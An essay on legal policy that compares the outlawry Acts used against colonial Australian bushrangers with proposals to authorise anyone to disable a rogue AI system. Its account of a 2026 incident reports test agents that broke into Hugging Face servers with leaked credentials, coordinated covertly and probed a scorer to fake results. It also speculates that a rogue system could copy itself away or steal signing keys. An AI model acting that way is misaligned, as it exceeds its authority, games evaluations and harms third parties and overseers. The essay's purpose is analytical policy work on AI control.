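# Authorising anyone to disable a rogue AI system: lessons from the outlawry statutes of colonial Australia

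## Outlaws, bushrangers and rogue AI systems

Outlawry is a legal process that withdraws some of the law's protection from a person who will not surrender to face a charge. It was an old part of English law that had lost most of its force in England by 1865, when the New South Wales legislature revived it against bushrangers, the armed robbers who lived in the Australian bush. Under the colony's Felons Apprehension Act, a judge could declare a fugitive an outlaw, and anyone could then take him "alive or dead" without being held legally responsible for the force used. Victoria and Queensland copied the Act, and New South Wales kept a version of it in its statutes until 1976.

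In 2026 a similar problem arose over who may switch off an AI system that escapes the control of the company that built it and starts doing damage. The people best placed to act may have no connection with the system, and interfering with somebody else's computers is ordinarily a crime. The colonial legislators protected people in that position by lifting the threat of prosecution from everybody at once. Nobody appears to have proposed outlawry as a model for AI, so this report has to justify the comparison itself, one part of outlawry at a time.

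### Outlawry in English law

Under common law, the law English judges developed case by case, a man accused of an offence became an outlaw if he failed to come to court and stayed away while the sheriff called for him at five successive sittings of the county court. Eburn (2005), in *Outlawry in Colonial Australia*, treats this as a punishment for failing to appear, separate from any punishment for the original offence. In practice, though, a man outlawed on a charge of felony (a serious crime, often a capital one) was also convicted of the felony, whether or not he had committed it. A court that later caught him had only to ask if he had anything to say before it passed sentence. The report of an English case of 1770 describes many men "who never were tried" and were executed on the outlawry alone.

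Early law did not require the court to capture the outlaw. Pollock and Maitland, the historians of medieval English law whom Eburn quotes, describe a right and duty of every man to hunt him down "like a wild beast and slay him". Lawyers called his condition *caput lupinum*, the wolf's head. Nobody could lawfully feed or shelter him. This is easier to understand in a country without a police force. A court that had no means of fetching a man could still tell his neighbours that they were allowed to kill him.

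English legal writers dated the end of the licence to kill outlaws as far back as the reign of Edward III, in the fourteenth century. In 1769 William Blackstone, the standard authority on the common law, described the wolf's head as a thing of the past. He wrote that the law still protected an outlaw's life and that "no man is intitled to kill him wantonly or wilfully". Anyone who did so committed murder, unless the death occurred in an attempt to arrest him. Outlawry remained in English criminal law until 1938, but it had become much more like a warrant than a death sentence, used to get a man into court.

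Under the older rule of outlawry, a private person could kill an outlaw on sight, whereas under the later rule he could use force only while arresting the outlaw. The colonists of 1865 knew both rules and chose the older one.

### The bushranging crisis

The first bushrangers were convicts who had escaped into the bush. By the 1820s the word covered anyone who lived there by armed robbery, and the mid-century gold rushes gave them much more to steal. In June 1862 a gang led by Frank Gardiner committed the largest gold robbery in Australian history, taking about 77 kilograms from a gold escort near Eugowra, in the west of New South Wales. Two years later police found Gardiner running a general store in Queensland, and a court sentenced him to 32 years in prison. His associates Ben Hall and John Gilbert kept robbing without him. Another robber, Dan Morgan, was about as notorious as Hall.

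The police did so badly partly because of distance and partly because many local people sided with the robbers. Eburn describes this support as close to a political constituency, which threatened the government's hold on the remoter districts as well as travellers' property.

Between 1830 and 1853 the colony had a series of emergency Acts that let anyone detain a person they reasonably suspected of being an escaped convict or an armed robber, and gave the captor a defence if the suspect turned out to be innocent. The last of these lapsed at the end of 1853, and the legislature passed nothing similar for more than a decade. On 10 February 1865 a correspondent signing himself "Justice" suggested in the *Sydney Morning Herald* that bushrangers who were guilty of murder and would not surrender should be convicted in their absence and then outlawed. An editorial in the paper supported the idea.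 A month later the government put a bill before the legislature, and it completed its passage on 8 April, after 29 days.

The best defence of the new Act came from the colony's Chief Justice, Alfred Stephen, at the opening of a court session at Goulburn. As Stephen understood the common law, anyone trying to arrest a suspected felon had to call on him to surrender before using force. That was reasonable with an ordinary thief, but with Hall or Morgan it meant alerting a well-armed man who might then shoot. Stephen said the warning gave the robber "one more chance of his life, and of escape", and it also gave him a chance to commit another murder. A settler who shot without warning might save his own life but then be tried for killing the robber.

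It is less clear how accurately Stephen described the law. Eburn finds that Stephen cited no direct authority for the duty to challenge, and relied on a note in Blackstone to show that a citizen's power of arrest was uncertain. Older colonial rulings supported Stephen's view. In 1825 another Chief Justice, Francis Forbes, warned that constables were "not allowed to resort to force unless opposed by force", and in 1834 Justice Burton held that force was lawful only where the felon fled and could not otherwise be caught. But none of this quite amounted to a settled rule for a farmer who found Ben Hall in his yard. Whether Stephen was right hardly mattered in the crisis, because a real chance of a murder charge will deter a person from shooting even if a good lawyer could get him acquitted.

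Morgan's death showed how fine the line was between lawful killing and murder. He had taken over Peechelba station, a large farm in Victoria, and was driving the owner and three others ahead of him at gunpoint when an employee named Quinlan shot him in the back. The *Herald* argued that Quinlan had needed no new law to justify the shot, because Morgan was in the middle of a crime and was pointing his pistol at people who feared for their lives. If Morgan had only been walking up to the house, the paper said, Quinlan could have been prosecuted for murder. The outlawry Act, which had just received royal assent, was meant to protect someone who shot an outlaw in those circumstances.

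### What a rogue AI system is

Physically, a modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does its job well. The file does nothing until a computer loads and runs it, and each running copy is called an instance. One company can run thousands of instances of the same weights at once, and anyone who gets a copy of the file and has powerful enough computers can run more. An agent is an instance that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one.

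An AI system's developer, operator and host can be different parties. The developer trains the model, the operator sets it to work, and the host is the company or person whose computers it runs on. Sometimes a single firm is all three, but a hospital might operate an assistant that one company developed and that runs in another company's data centre.

In this report, a rogue AI system is one that acts against the intentions of its developer and operator and is no longer under their effective control. Both conditions are necessary. A model that commits fraud at a criminal's direction is dangerous but not rogue, because it is doing what its operator wants. A chatbot that insults customers against its operator's wishes is not rogue either if the operator can still turn it off. Politicians use the phrase more loosely. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress, spoke of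 systems that can "go rogue, behave in extremely dangerous ways, or even resist human intervention" (SiliconANGLE, *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm*, 2026).

Disabling such a system means stopping it from acting, by measures that range from mild to severe. Lieu's bill would have developers build in ways to throttle a model, suspend it or turn it off, while Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes a California plan with several layers of intervention instead of a single switch. A host can pause an instance or cut its network connection, and later undo either step. Deleting the weights is permanent if no other copy exists, and so is destroying the machines that hold the only copy. The difference between reversible and permanent measures resembles the one between Blackstone's rule and the wolf's head. AI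 systems add a complication that bushrangers did not, because stopping an instance leaves the weights intact and deleting the weights from one computer does not affect a copy on another.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The bill in Washington and the plan in California both followed an actual case. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, though nobody had told them to.

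In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off, to measure the models' full capabilities, and in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no route to the internet or to one another. Some of the tasks were very hard and some were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages to each other were among these 198.

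Agents had found that they could leave such messages in a store of software packages that they all shared. The first dates from 12 May, during training, and an internal team at OpenAI noticed this sort of activity late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic took the store down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board as a side effect, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

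By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened on it. Two investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI reading transcripts. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent took on the role of coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July another found working Hugging Face login credentials left exposed online and posted them for the rest. On 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and by that afternoon about 700 had joined the attack.

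The agents' goal was oddly small: they wanted credit for flags they had not earned. They had worked out how to fake the flags within hours, but their messages show that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject the fakes. They spent most of their effort finding out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Many agents recorded in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and went ahead anyway. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and, a few words later, "Yet goal solution." During the attack, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

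The victim, Hugging Face, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that its own AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. It also reported that it had closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July. According to a later timeline from the company, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems and took about 17,600 separate actions that it could reconstruct. The company may have been lucky, because early on 12 July a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including every central coordinator of the attack that METR identified. METR could not establish why.

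At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, or whether they ran on a commercial model that somebody had tricked or an open one on private machines. It went to the police. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff had to use an openly available Chinese model instead.

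OpenAI did not know either, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists this among its main takeaways. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert flagged agents inside OpenAI's own network, where they had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that it had already cancelled two of them in response to the break-in. OpenAI stopped the tests and went public on 21 July, but took longer to shut down the model. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, and had locked down the weights. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives.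 On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic, three weeks after the agents had reached the internet and sixteen days after Hugging Face had shut them out. The dates for OpenAI's response are the company's own, since METR's terms of reference excluded that response.

The agents plainly acted against OpenAI's intentions, but it is harder to say whether they were outside its control, as a rogue system in the full sense would be. The instances ran in OpenAI's research environment and OpenAI held the weights, so it could have stopped them at any moment, and it did stop them soon after it understood what was happening. For most of July it did not know there was anything to stop, which was a failure of control, though a curable one. If Hugging Face had known on 13 July whose agents these were, a telephone call would have done more good than any licence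 to hit back. An outlawry law would really be tested if the weights were on the computers of somebody who could not or would not turn them off. The July incident was not such a case, but it was not a one-off either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Anthropic, a rival developer, had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies.

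### No trial, no body, no kin

Could a legislature sensibly create an open licence against a rogue AI system? Such a licence would permit anyone to disable the system, without applying for permission, once some authority had declared it a target. The colonial Acts are a historical example in which both the licence holders and the targets were people. The analogy with AI systems seems likely to fail in at least three places.

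Outlawry was first a way of getting someone to court. The summons told the fugitive where to appear and by when, and if he did, the process stopped and an ordinary trial began. The declaration of outlawry was tolerable largely because he had refused that offer. An AI system cannot be charged or tried, so a summons would be an empty formality and failure to appear would prove nothing.

Quinlan could stop Morgan with one shot because Morgan was one man, but the attack on Hugging Face came from hundreds of instances of more than one model. Most of the activity came from the internal prototype, though *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was also selling to the public. A declaration against GPT-5.6 Sol as a whole would have covered the copies that customers were using for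 ordinary work, while one against particular instances could have been out of date within hours.

Bushrangers also relied on other people for food and horses. A government that could not catch a bushranger could still threaten his relatives, and the Acts put heavy penalties on anyone who harboured an outlaw. An AI system has no family, but it needs computers and electricity, and a government might be able to put the same pressure on whoever supplies them. However, a host may not know what is running on its machines. In July the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, but OpenAI only learned of their attack on Hugging Face a week after Hugging Face had thrown them out.

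## How a target is declared, and what stands in for a trial

Before anyone could lawfully shoot an outlaw on sight, a court had to offer him a trial and he had to fail to appear. The New South Wales Parliament set out the steps in an 1865 statute, whose full title begins *An Act to facilitate the taking or apprehending of Persons*. Victoria copied them with small changes in 1878, when its government wanted to outlaw Ned Kelly's gang of four for killing police at Stringybark Creek. The Victorian judge's order gives a date for nearly every step, so the Kelly case is the easiest to follow.

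### From sworn charge to proclamation

The process started like any other prosecution. Someone swore before a justice of the peace, a local magistrate, that a person had committed a crime punishable by death, and the justice issued a warrant. The Argus printed the order against Ned Kelly's brother Dan in *The Police Murders* (1878). According to the order, William Mainwaring swore the charge on 1 November, six days after the killings and on the day the Act became law.

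The charge could describe a person instead of naming him. Nobody was yet sure who the other two members of the Kelly gang were, so the Chief Justice addressed one summons to a "man whose name is unknown, but whose person is described as aforesaid", according to the text on the history website KellyGang. He later outlawed both unknown men along with the Kellys.

The Attorney General, the government's chief law officer, then had to take up the case. In New South Wales he filed a formal charge, called an information, in the Supreme Court. The Victorian text, which KellyGang reproduces in *Felons Apprehension Act*, required only an application to a judge in chambers (outside open court). In both colonies a settler with a grudge could swear a charge against his neighbour, but a public official decided whether to pursue it.

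Next, a Supreme Court judge read an affidavit, a sworn written statement. It had to satisfy him that the charge and the warrant existed, that the accused was at large, and that the accused "will probably resist all attempts by the ordinary legal means to apprehend him". The judge could then issue his own warrant and order a summons, but he could also refuse, because the Act used the word "may". In the Kelly case the affidavit came from Frederick Standish, the head of the Victorian police. The Act made no provision for anyone to question him or to speak for the accused.

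The summons told the fugitive to surrender at a stated place by a stated day. It went into the Gazette, the government's official newspaper, and the judge also had to choose the other newspapers and places most likely to bring it to his notice. Chief Justice William Stawell chose ten newspapers, from the big Melbourne dailies down to the Jamieson Chronicle. The notices in *Government Advertisements*, signed by Stawell, gave the Kellys eight days to appear at Mansfield and ended with the warning "hereof you are not to fail at your peril". The court at Mansfield stayed open for them on the last day.

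If the man was still not in custody after the day set in the summons, any Supreme Court judge could declare him an outlaw. This required a second affidavit, showing that the summons had been published and that the man had failed to appear. Eburn points out that the Act does not specify who should swear it; in Victoria it was Standish again. It did not matter whether the fugitive had seen the summons in a newspaper. The judge had very little left to decide, because under the Act such a man "shall" be deemed outlawed.

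Finally the Governor, on the advice of his ministers, proclaimed the outlawry in the Gazette and in at least one city and one country newspaper. Only then could the public use force without legal liability, and only against an outlaw who was armed or who they had good reason to think was armed. In the Kelly case the declaration and the proclamation were both made on 15 November. According to State Library Victoria's *Proclamation declaring Daniel and Edward Kelly outlaws*, the government also had the proclamation of Ned and Dan printed as a poster for post offices and police stations.

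Victoria took fourteen days to go from a sworn charge to an open licence. New South Wales had been slower in 1865. The Attorney General charged Ben Hall, John Gilbert and John Dunn on 12 April, and Gilbert and Dunn were proclaimed on 10 May, after the police had shot Hall. In 1900 the colony took three months to outlaw Jimmy and Joe Governor, although the Act was in force throughout, so the procedure cannot explain all of the delay.

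Nobody had to prove at any stage that the accused had killed somebody. The magistrate relied on a sworn accusation, and the judge relied on a policeman's opinion that the man would fight. The accused became an outlaw by failing to turn up, which was very easy to prove.

### Proof by Gazette

A settler who shot an outlaw might still find himself in court, and he could hardly be expected to prove that a magistrate in another town had taken an oath properly. Section 3 of the 1865 Act let him rely on a copy of the Gazette instead. The proclamation printed there was evidence that a judge had duly outlawed the man, and the published summons was evidence of whatever it stated.

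An old copy of the Gazette looks exactly like a current one, so this kind of proof cannot show whether an outlawry is still in force. Victoria's temporary Act was extended once and lapsed on 26 June 1880, when the parliamentary session ended. Two days later the police surrounded the Kelly gang at Glenrowan, and Joe Byrne, one of the men Stawell had outlawed without naming, died in the siege. The inquiry into his death heard the proclamation and the Gazette papers read out, and found that the police had shot "the outlaw Joseph Byrne" in the course of their duty. Eburn notes that the magistrate does not appear to have asked whether the outlawry had lapsed.

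The Act's expiry probably made no difference to the police, who could rely on the ordinary law because Byrne was resisting arrest. A farmer who had found Byrne asleep on 27 June and shot him would have been in a much worse position. He would have believed the proclamation, but the Act behind it had expired the day before.

### Outlaws from the next colony

The Kellys lived in Victoria, near the border with New South Wales, and committed crimes in both colonies. A Victorian outlawry had no force in New South Wales, so the New South Wales Parliament revived its lapsed statute as the *Felons Apprehension Act of 1879* and added a provision for outlaws from elsewhere.

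The bill for the *Felons Apprehension Act of 1879*, as the lower house passed it on 20 February, let a New South Wales judge adopt another colony's outlawry without a new summons. The judge had to be satisfied that the other colony had followed its own law, that New South Wales would also have outlawed the man for his crime, and that he was or had been in New South Wales. The upper house seems to have objected, since a short news item from the time, *New South Wales* (Papers Past), describes the lower house as "insisting" on a provision about outlaws of another colony.

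The resulting Act of 4 March had more safeguards. The judge had to issue a fresh warrant and a fresh summons, and the fugitive got another day on which to surrender, this time so that New South Wales could return him to the colony that wanted him. But the Act went further than the 1865 law in one respect. Under the earlier law, a New South Wales proclamation was "evidence" of an outlawry, which someone could in principle contradict, whereas the new Act made any colony's Gazette "conclusive evidence for all purposes" that the outlawry was in order, which ruled out any challenge.

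The section that created outlaws was badly drafted. It began with the words "If the person so charged shall not surrender himself for trial", but a man wanted only in Victoria faced no charge in New South Wales, and he was summoned for transfer, not for trial. Within a month Parliament had to pass *A Bill To amend the "Felons Apprehension Act of 1879"*, which replaced both sections because "doubts might arise". New South Wales never outlawed the Kellys.

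The colonies were neighbours under one Crown, with almost identical statutes and a shared enemy. An escaped AI system could be running in five countries that have none of this in common. A rule like the one in the bill of February 1879, under which foreign declarations were adopted almost automatically, would be quick. But it would also let one government authorise anyone to disable another country's commercial models, particularly if that government's official notice counted as conclusive. The slower rule, under which a local judge considers the case afresh, seems better here, even though the system may have moved elsewhere before the judge finishes.

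### Expiry and renewal

The legislators of 1865 limited their Act to one year. If Parliament was not sitting when the year ended, the Act continued until two months into the next session, which is why it was still in force in September 1866. Thomas Clarke and Patrick Connell were then outlaws at large, and they would have regained the protection of the ordinary law if the Act had lapsed. Parliament passed the *Felons Apprehension Act Continuation Act 1866*, which extended the licence for another year on the same terms, and then let it lapse.

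The legislators who had granted this emergency power had to come back, look at who was still at large, and vote again, as an emergency power should require.

The 1879 Act had no expiry clause, and neither did the *Felons Apprehension Act, 1899*, which tidied it up and replaced it. New South Wales outlawed two more people, the Governor brothers, and nobody after 1900. *Statute Law Revision* (1971), a NSW Law Reform Commission report signed in December 1970, recommended repealing the 1899 Act on the ground of "social and industrial change and progress". Its other example of a law outdated in this way was an Act on the size of baskets for carrying coal off ships. Parliament repealed the outlawry law on 2 November 1976, in the schedule of the *Statute Law Revision Act, 1976*, along with old laws on road tolls and public loans. The power to have a citizen shot on sight had remained in law for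 76 years after its last use, apparently because nobody had got round to removing it.

In every version that had an expiry clause, the clause applied to the Act as a whole. A declaration against a particular person had no end date of its own, and the Acts contain no procedure for cancelling one. A law for AI systems would need both an end date for each declaration and a way to cancel it. A developer might regain control of its model within hours, and anyone still attacking the model would then be attacking an ordinary company's property.

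### R v Jimmy Governor

The question of what outlawry did to a man's right to a trial came up only once, in the case of Jimmy Governor, 35 years after the first Act. In July 1900 Governor, a 25-year-old Aboriginal man, and two others, one of them his brother, attacked his employer's household at Breelong. *Besieged at Home* (Biber, 2008) lists five dead there and four more while the brothers were on the run. Governor's pursuers captured him alive about a week after a judge outlawed him, and the colony tried him for murder.

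Jimmy Governor's lawyer relied on the old English rule that outlawry for felony counted as a conviction. The lawyer argued that the colonial Acts had changed how a court made somebody an outlaw but not the consequences, so Governor was already a convicted murderer and could not be tried again for the same crime. The lawyer conceded that the court could go straight to a death sentence, and gambled that no government would execute a man who had never had a hearing. The Otago Witness briefly reported the plea and its failure in *Trial of Jimmy Governor* (1900). The judge held that the local law provided for an ordinary trial even after outlawry. Governor pleaded not guilty, and the jury convicted him the next day.

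According to Eburn, the Supreme Court relied mostly on its disbelief that Parliament could have meant people to hang without trial. Justice Stephen accepted that English law had worked in the way the lawyer described and remarked that "One is startled at the consequences of such a law". Eburn doubts the court's account of what Parliament intended. He finds no sign in the debates that the legislators had considered what would happen to an outlaw taken alive, and suspects that many of them would have been glad to save the expense of a trial. He also thinks the lawyer exaggerated, since an outlaw at common law could speak before sentence and say that he was innocent or that the outlawry was defective.

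The wording of the Acts supports the court's view better than its sense of shock does. Under every version, the judge issues the warrant so that the accused may "take his trial". If an outlaw is later convicted, every version also cancels any transfer of property he made "before his conviction". That clause would make no sense if an outlaw were already a convict.

This decision made clear that the Acts were a means of forcing a trial. The threat of lawful killing was meant to make surrender more attractive, and it ended once the outlaw was in custody. Surrender still offered little advantage, since every outlaw who stood trial was hanged.

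### Nobody to answer the summons

None of this can work directly on an AI system, which no court can try. A court could publish a notice telling a system to shut itself down, and some systems might comply, but people would need a licence to disable only the systems that didn't.

A trial protects the accused from punishment for something he did not do, a right the law does not currently give AI systems. But a mistaken declaration would harm the system's owner and everyone who depends on it. These people do have rights, and they could be given a hearing even without a trial.

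The bigger loss is evidence. Colonial judges could leave the facts of the murder for later because they could rely on the fugitive's failure to appear, which was simpler to establish. Without a summons, a judge would first have to decide whether the system really is rogue, which is difficult. OpenAI, with full access to its own computers, needed nine days to connect its agents with the July break-in. A judge with an affidavit and an hour to consider it is unlikely to do better.

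The most promising substitute is to summon the owner. A court would order the company responsible for a system to stop it by a certain hour and to show that it had done so. If the company complies, the emergency is over and nobody needs a licence. If it does not, the court has a fact that is easy to prove, much like the empty courtroom at Mansfield. An owner's failure to stop a system is strong evidence that the system is out of control, whereas a bushranger's absence was weak evidence that he had killed anyone. It does not show that the system is dangerous, so the court would still want sworn evidence of serious harm, just as the Acts required a sworn charge of a capital crime.

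This depends on knowing who the owner is, and in mid-July neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. If a court had published a notice to whoever was running them, OpenAI would have read it and assumed it was meant for somebody else. A notice to an unknown owner would therefore have to include technical traces that companies could compare with their own records, just as Stawell's summons described a man he could not name.

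A public notice could also help a rogue AI system escape. Ben Hall already knew the police were after him, so he learned nothing useful from a notice in the newspaper. But an AI agent with web access might read that it will become a lawful target at noon and copy itself to other machines before then. Where the owner is known, the court would do better to contact them privately before publishing the notice.

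### Proceedings against a thing

Courts sometimes proceed against an object instead of a person. For centuries, English law required that an object that had caused a death, such as a cart, be forfeited to the Crown. Parliament abolished the practice in 1846. Shipping law still allows a creditor to sue a ship. A court officer detains the vessel in port, and an owner who wants it back must argue the case in court or put up money as security. American prosecutors use a similar procedure to confiscate property connected with crime. An appeal court decided one such case, *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins*, in 2008.

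This partly solves the problem of the missing defendant. The court gives notice to anybody with a claim to the shark fins, and the claimants argue the case, so the court does not have to pretend that the fins committed an offence or could explain themselves. The weights of an AI model could be the subject of a case in the same way, and the procedure works quite well when the owner is unknown at the start.

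Proceedings against a thing cannot reach property that the court does not control. A ship's creditor waits until the ship is in harbour. If the only copies of a model are on computers abroad, or on machines that nobody has located, the court officer has nothing to detain. Such proceedings also normally end with one official holding the thing, so although they are a good model for the hearing, they are a poor one for a licence that lets the whole public attack.

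### Acting first and arguing afterwards

Courts already have a procedure for cases that cannot wait. A judge can make an urgent order after hearing only one side, if the applicant swears to facts showing that serious harm will happen before the other side can be heard. Such an order is temporary. In American federal courts it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the other side can ask the court to set it aside sooner.

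The colonial procedure was one-sided throughout, so in this respect it needs little adaptation. A man could stop the process by surrendering, but the Acts set no date for a second hearing, at which a judge would reconsider whether he should be an outlaw.

Review afterwards can only correct a mistake if the target can be restored. A dead bushranger could not be, but an AI system may be if it was disabled reversibly. A mistaken suspension could still do harm, for instance if a hospital was relying on the system, but the owner could restart it and claim compensation for the interruption. It would make sense to let an order made without hearing the owner permit suspension on fairly thin evidence, and to allow permanent deletion only after a hearing with the owner present. The Acts did not separate reversible from irreversible measures in this way. They allowed an outlaw to be taken "alive or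 dead" and left the choice to whoever found him.

### Speed, authority and forgery

On the Kelly timetable, a charge sworn on 11 July 2026, when agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, would have led to a licence on 25 July. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, twelve days earlier. While inside, the agents averaged about one action every twelve seconds.

Much of the colonial delay was meant to give the news time to reach the fugitive in the bush, and a modern procedure could drop it. A technical agency might need a few hours to prepare a sworn statement, a judge on night duty another hour or two, and the owner two hours to respond. Publication would be immediate. A total of half a day is optimistic but plausible, and at July's rate the agents would still have taken some 3,500 actions before anyone was authorised to interfere with them.

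A declaration is therefore close to useless in the first hours of an attack, when victims have to rely on the powers they already have over their own machines, as Hugging Face did. The colonial Acts, too, were meant for later use, against men who had been robbing the same district for months. The nearest equivalent would be a model that has copied itself onto computers whose owners cannot be found or will not help, and that is still running weeks later. With a target like that, losing a day to a court hearing matters much less.

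The declaration could come from the developer, a government minister or a judge, but each has drawbacks. The developer knows the system best, but it has the most to lose by admitting that it has lost control. It can also misjudge the danger, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. A minister could act quickly, but might be tempted to act against a company he disliked. A judge is more independent, but would depend on expert evidence as heavily as Stawell depended on Standish. Under the colonial statutes, the Attorney General had to ask for the declaration, a judge had to make it and the Governor had to proclaim it, so no single official could outlaw anybody. That division still looks sound, and with modern communications it need not be slow.

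Requiring both a court and a ministry to sign a declaration would also help against forgery, which was a minor worry in 1865. Section 3 protected people who relied on the proclamation "as published in the Gazette", so a forger would have had to fake an issue of the government's newspaper and explain why no other paper carried the news. A convincing fake of an online notice takes only a few minutes to make. The usual defence is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. This works only while the key stays secret, and after the July incident a declaring authority would have to assume that its target might try to steal the key. A system that succeeded could outlaw the software defending against it, and thousands of well-meaning strangers might then disable that software. If the court and the ministry kept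 their keys on separate machines, a system that stole one key still couldn't issue a valid declaration.

A signature shows who issued a declaration, but not whether the declaration is still in force. This is the Glenrowan problem again, because a notice the authority cancelled an hour ago would still carry a valid signature. Anyone relying on the licence would have to check a live official list immediately before acting. An attacker could knock that list offline, so the law would also need a rule for when the list does not respond. The safe rule is that no one has a licence unless the list confirms the declaration, although a rogue system would then have an obvious reason to attack the list first.

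## What liability the licence removes

Chief Justice Stephen worried that a settler could be prosecuted for shooting a robber without first calling on him to surrender. Eburn quotes his description of such a shot as "righteously meant – but perhaps not in the strictness legally justifiable". The proclamation in the Gazette protected settlers from such a prosecution.

When the Victorian parliament debated its copy of the Act, a member named Madden made the same case more bluntly. He said that anyone who shot one of the gang without warning would be tried for murder, and that a jury would probably convict him of manslaughter. Under the bill, he could creep up on them and "shoot them down as he would shoot a kangaroo". So even a supporter of the bill thought the likely result under the old law was prison rather than hanging, though the risk of prison was still a good reason for a farmer not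 to go after the gang.

### The immunity clause

Section 2 of the 1865 New South Wales Act applied when somebody found a proclaimed outlaw "at large armed", or had "reasonable ground to believe that he is armed". This was the only condition on the use of force, and bushrangers almost always met it. The Act would have protected a settler who shot an outlaw at dusk because he mistook a stick for a rifle. It would not have protected a settler who watched an outlaw leave his guns with his horse and then shot him as he swam across a river.

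The 1865 wording left open whether an outlaw's reputation alone gave reasonable ground to believe he was armed. The outlaw John Gilbert, of Ben Hall's gang, was well known to carry guns, so a settler could argue that he always had such ground. The 1899 version, in the New South Wales Parliament's *Felons Apprehension*, required the outlaw to be found "under circumstances which afford reasonable ground" for that belief. This seems to require some sign from the encounter itself that the outlaw was armed, though the drafters may only have been tidying the grammar.

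If the condition was met, the statute provided that "it shall be lawful" for any of the Queen's subjects, "whether a constable or not", to take the outlaw. Lawyers distinguish a lawful act from one that is wrong but excused. Parliament made taking an outlaw lawful, so in principle neither a settler who shot an outlaw nor a neighbour who lent the settler the gun had done anything wrong in law.

He could also act "without being accountable for using of any deadly weapon in aid of such apprehension". The word "accountable" is not limited to criminal courts, so the clause seems to have blocked lawsuits as well as prosecutions. Eburn reads the equivalent protection in the Acts of 1830 to 1853 as covering lawsuits only. The clause covered only the use of a weapon. It did not allow a settler to break down his neighbour's door to reach the outlaw, because section 6 gave that power to magistrates,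 police officers and people helping them. The weapon also had to be used to capture the outlaw, so anyone who shot him after he was disarmed and tied up was committing murder.

The immunity solved Stephen's own problem because it applied "whether [the weapon's] use be preceded by a demand of surrender or not".

### Shooting the wrong man

The clause protected people who took "such outlaw", meaning the man the judge had declared an outlaw. It allowed for a reasonable mistake about whether he was armed, but not about who he was. It also did not mention a bystander hit by a stray bullet, or a companion of the outlaw who had not been outlawed himself.

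Killing the wrong man was a real risk in a colony with few photographs, and more so in Victoria, where the Chief Justice outlawed two men by description alone. Eburn found that in the New South Wales debate of 1866, two members, Buchanan and Foster, assumed that a citizen who killed an innocent man by mistake would have a defence. They were probably thinking of the general principle that a reasonable mistake of fact can excuse a crime. No killing of this kind under the Acts is known, so the courts never had to decide whether the defence applied.

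Even if Buchanan and Foster were right, a defence would only have kept the shooter out of prison. It would not have compensated the dead man's widow, and the Act gave her no claim on the government.

The legislators were much more careful about horses. Section 7 allowed a policeman chasing an outlaw to take any horse that was not actually working on the road, along with saddles, guns, food and ammunition. The members argued about this section at some length, and the President of the upper house said he "would not give up his horse to any constable, drunk or sober". The section entitled the owner to compensation. If he and the government could not agree on the amount, he could sue the Colonial Treasurer, and a court would set it.

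A farmer whose saddle the police borrowed for a week could claim compensation from the Treasury, but a family whose father was shot by mistake could at best sue the neighbour who fired. The legislators probably provided only for the farmer because they owned horses themselves and did not expect to be mistaken for a bushranger like Ben Hall. An immunity for disabling AI systems could easily repeat this omission, since its drafters will be thinking about the target and not about other people who use the same computer.

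### An engineer, a rogue agent and a clinic

Suppose that at two on a Sunday morning, a network engineer at an Australian university finds an AI agent inside the university's systems and traces it to a server rented from a small hosting company. From there, the agent is also breaking into other organisations, including a water utility. Nobody at the hosting company answers the phone. The engineer finds a flaw in the server's remote management system and uses it to cut the server off from the internet, which stops the attack. But the server also holds a local clinic's patient records, so for six hours the clinic's doctors have to treat people without being able to check their allergies or prescriptions.

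No declaration is in force, so the engineer has only the ordinary law to protect her. The current Criminal Code (Australian Parliament, 2026) sets a maximum of ten years in prison for impairing electronic communication to or from a computer, knowing that the impairment is unauthorised. Preventing communication counts as impairing it, and an act is unauthorised if the person is "not entitled" to do it. The prosecution does not have to prove that she intended or caused harm. Getting into the restricted management system could be a separate offence, with a maximum of two years. If she had also deleted the agent's files, she could face another charge, with a maximum of ten years, for modifying data while reckless about whether this would impair it.

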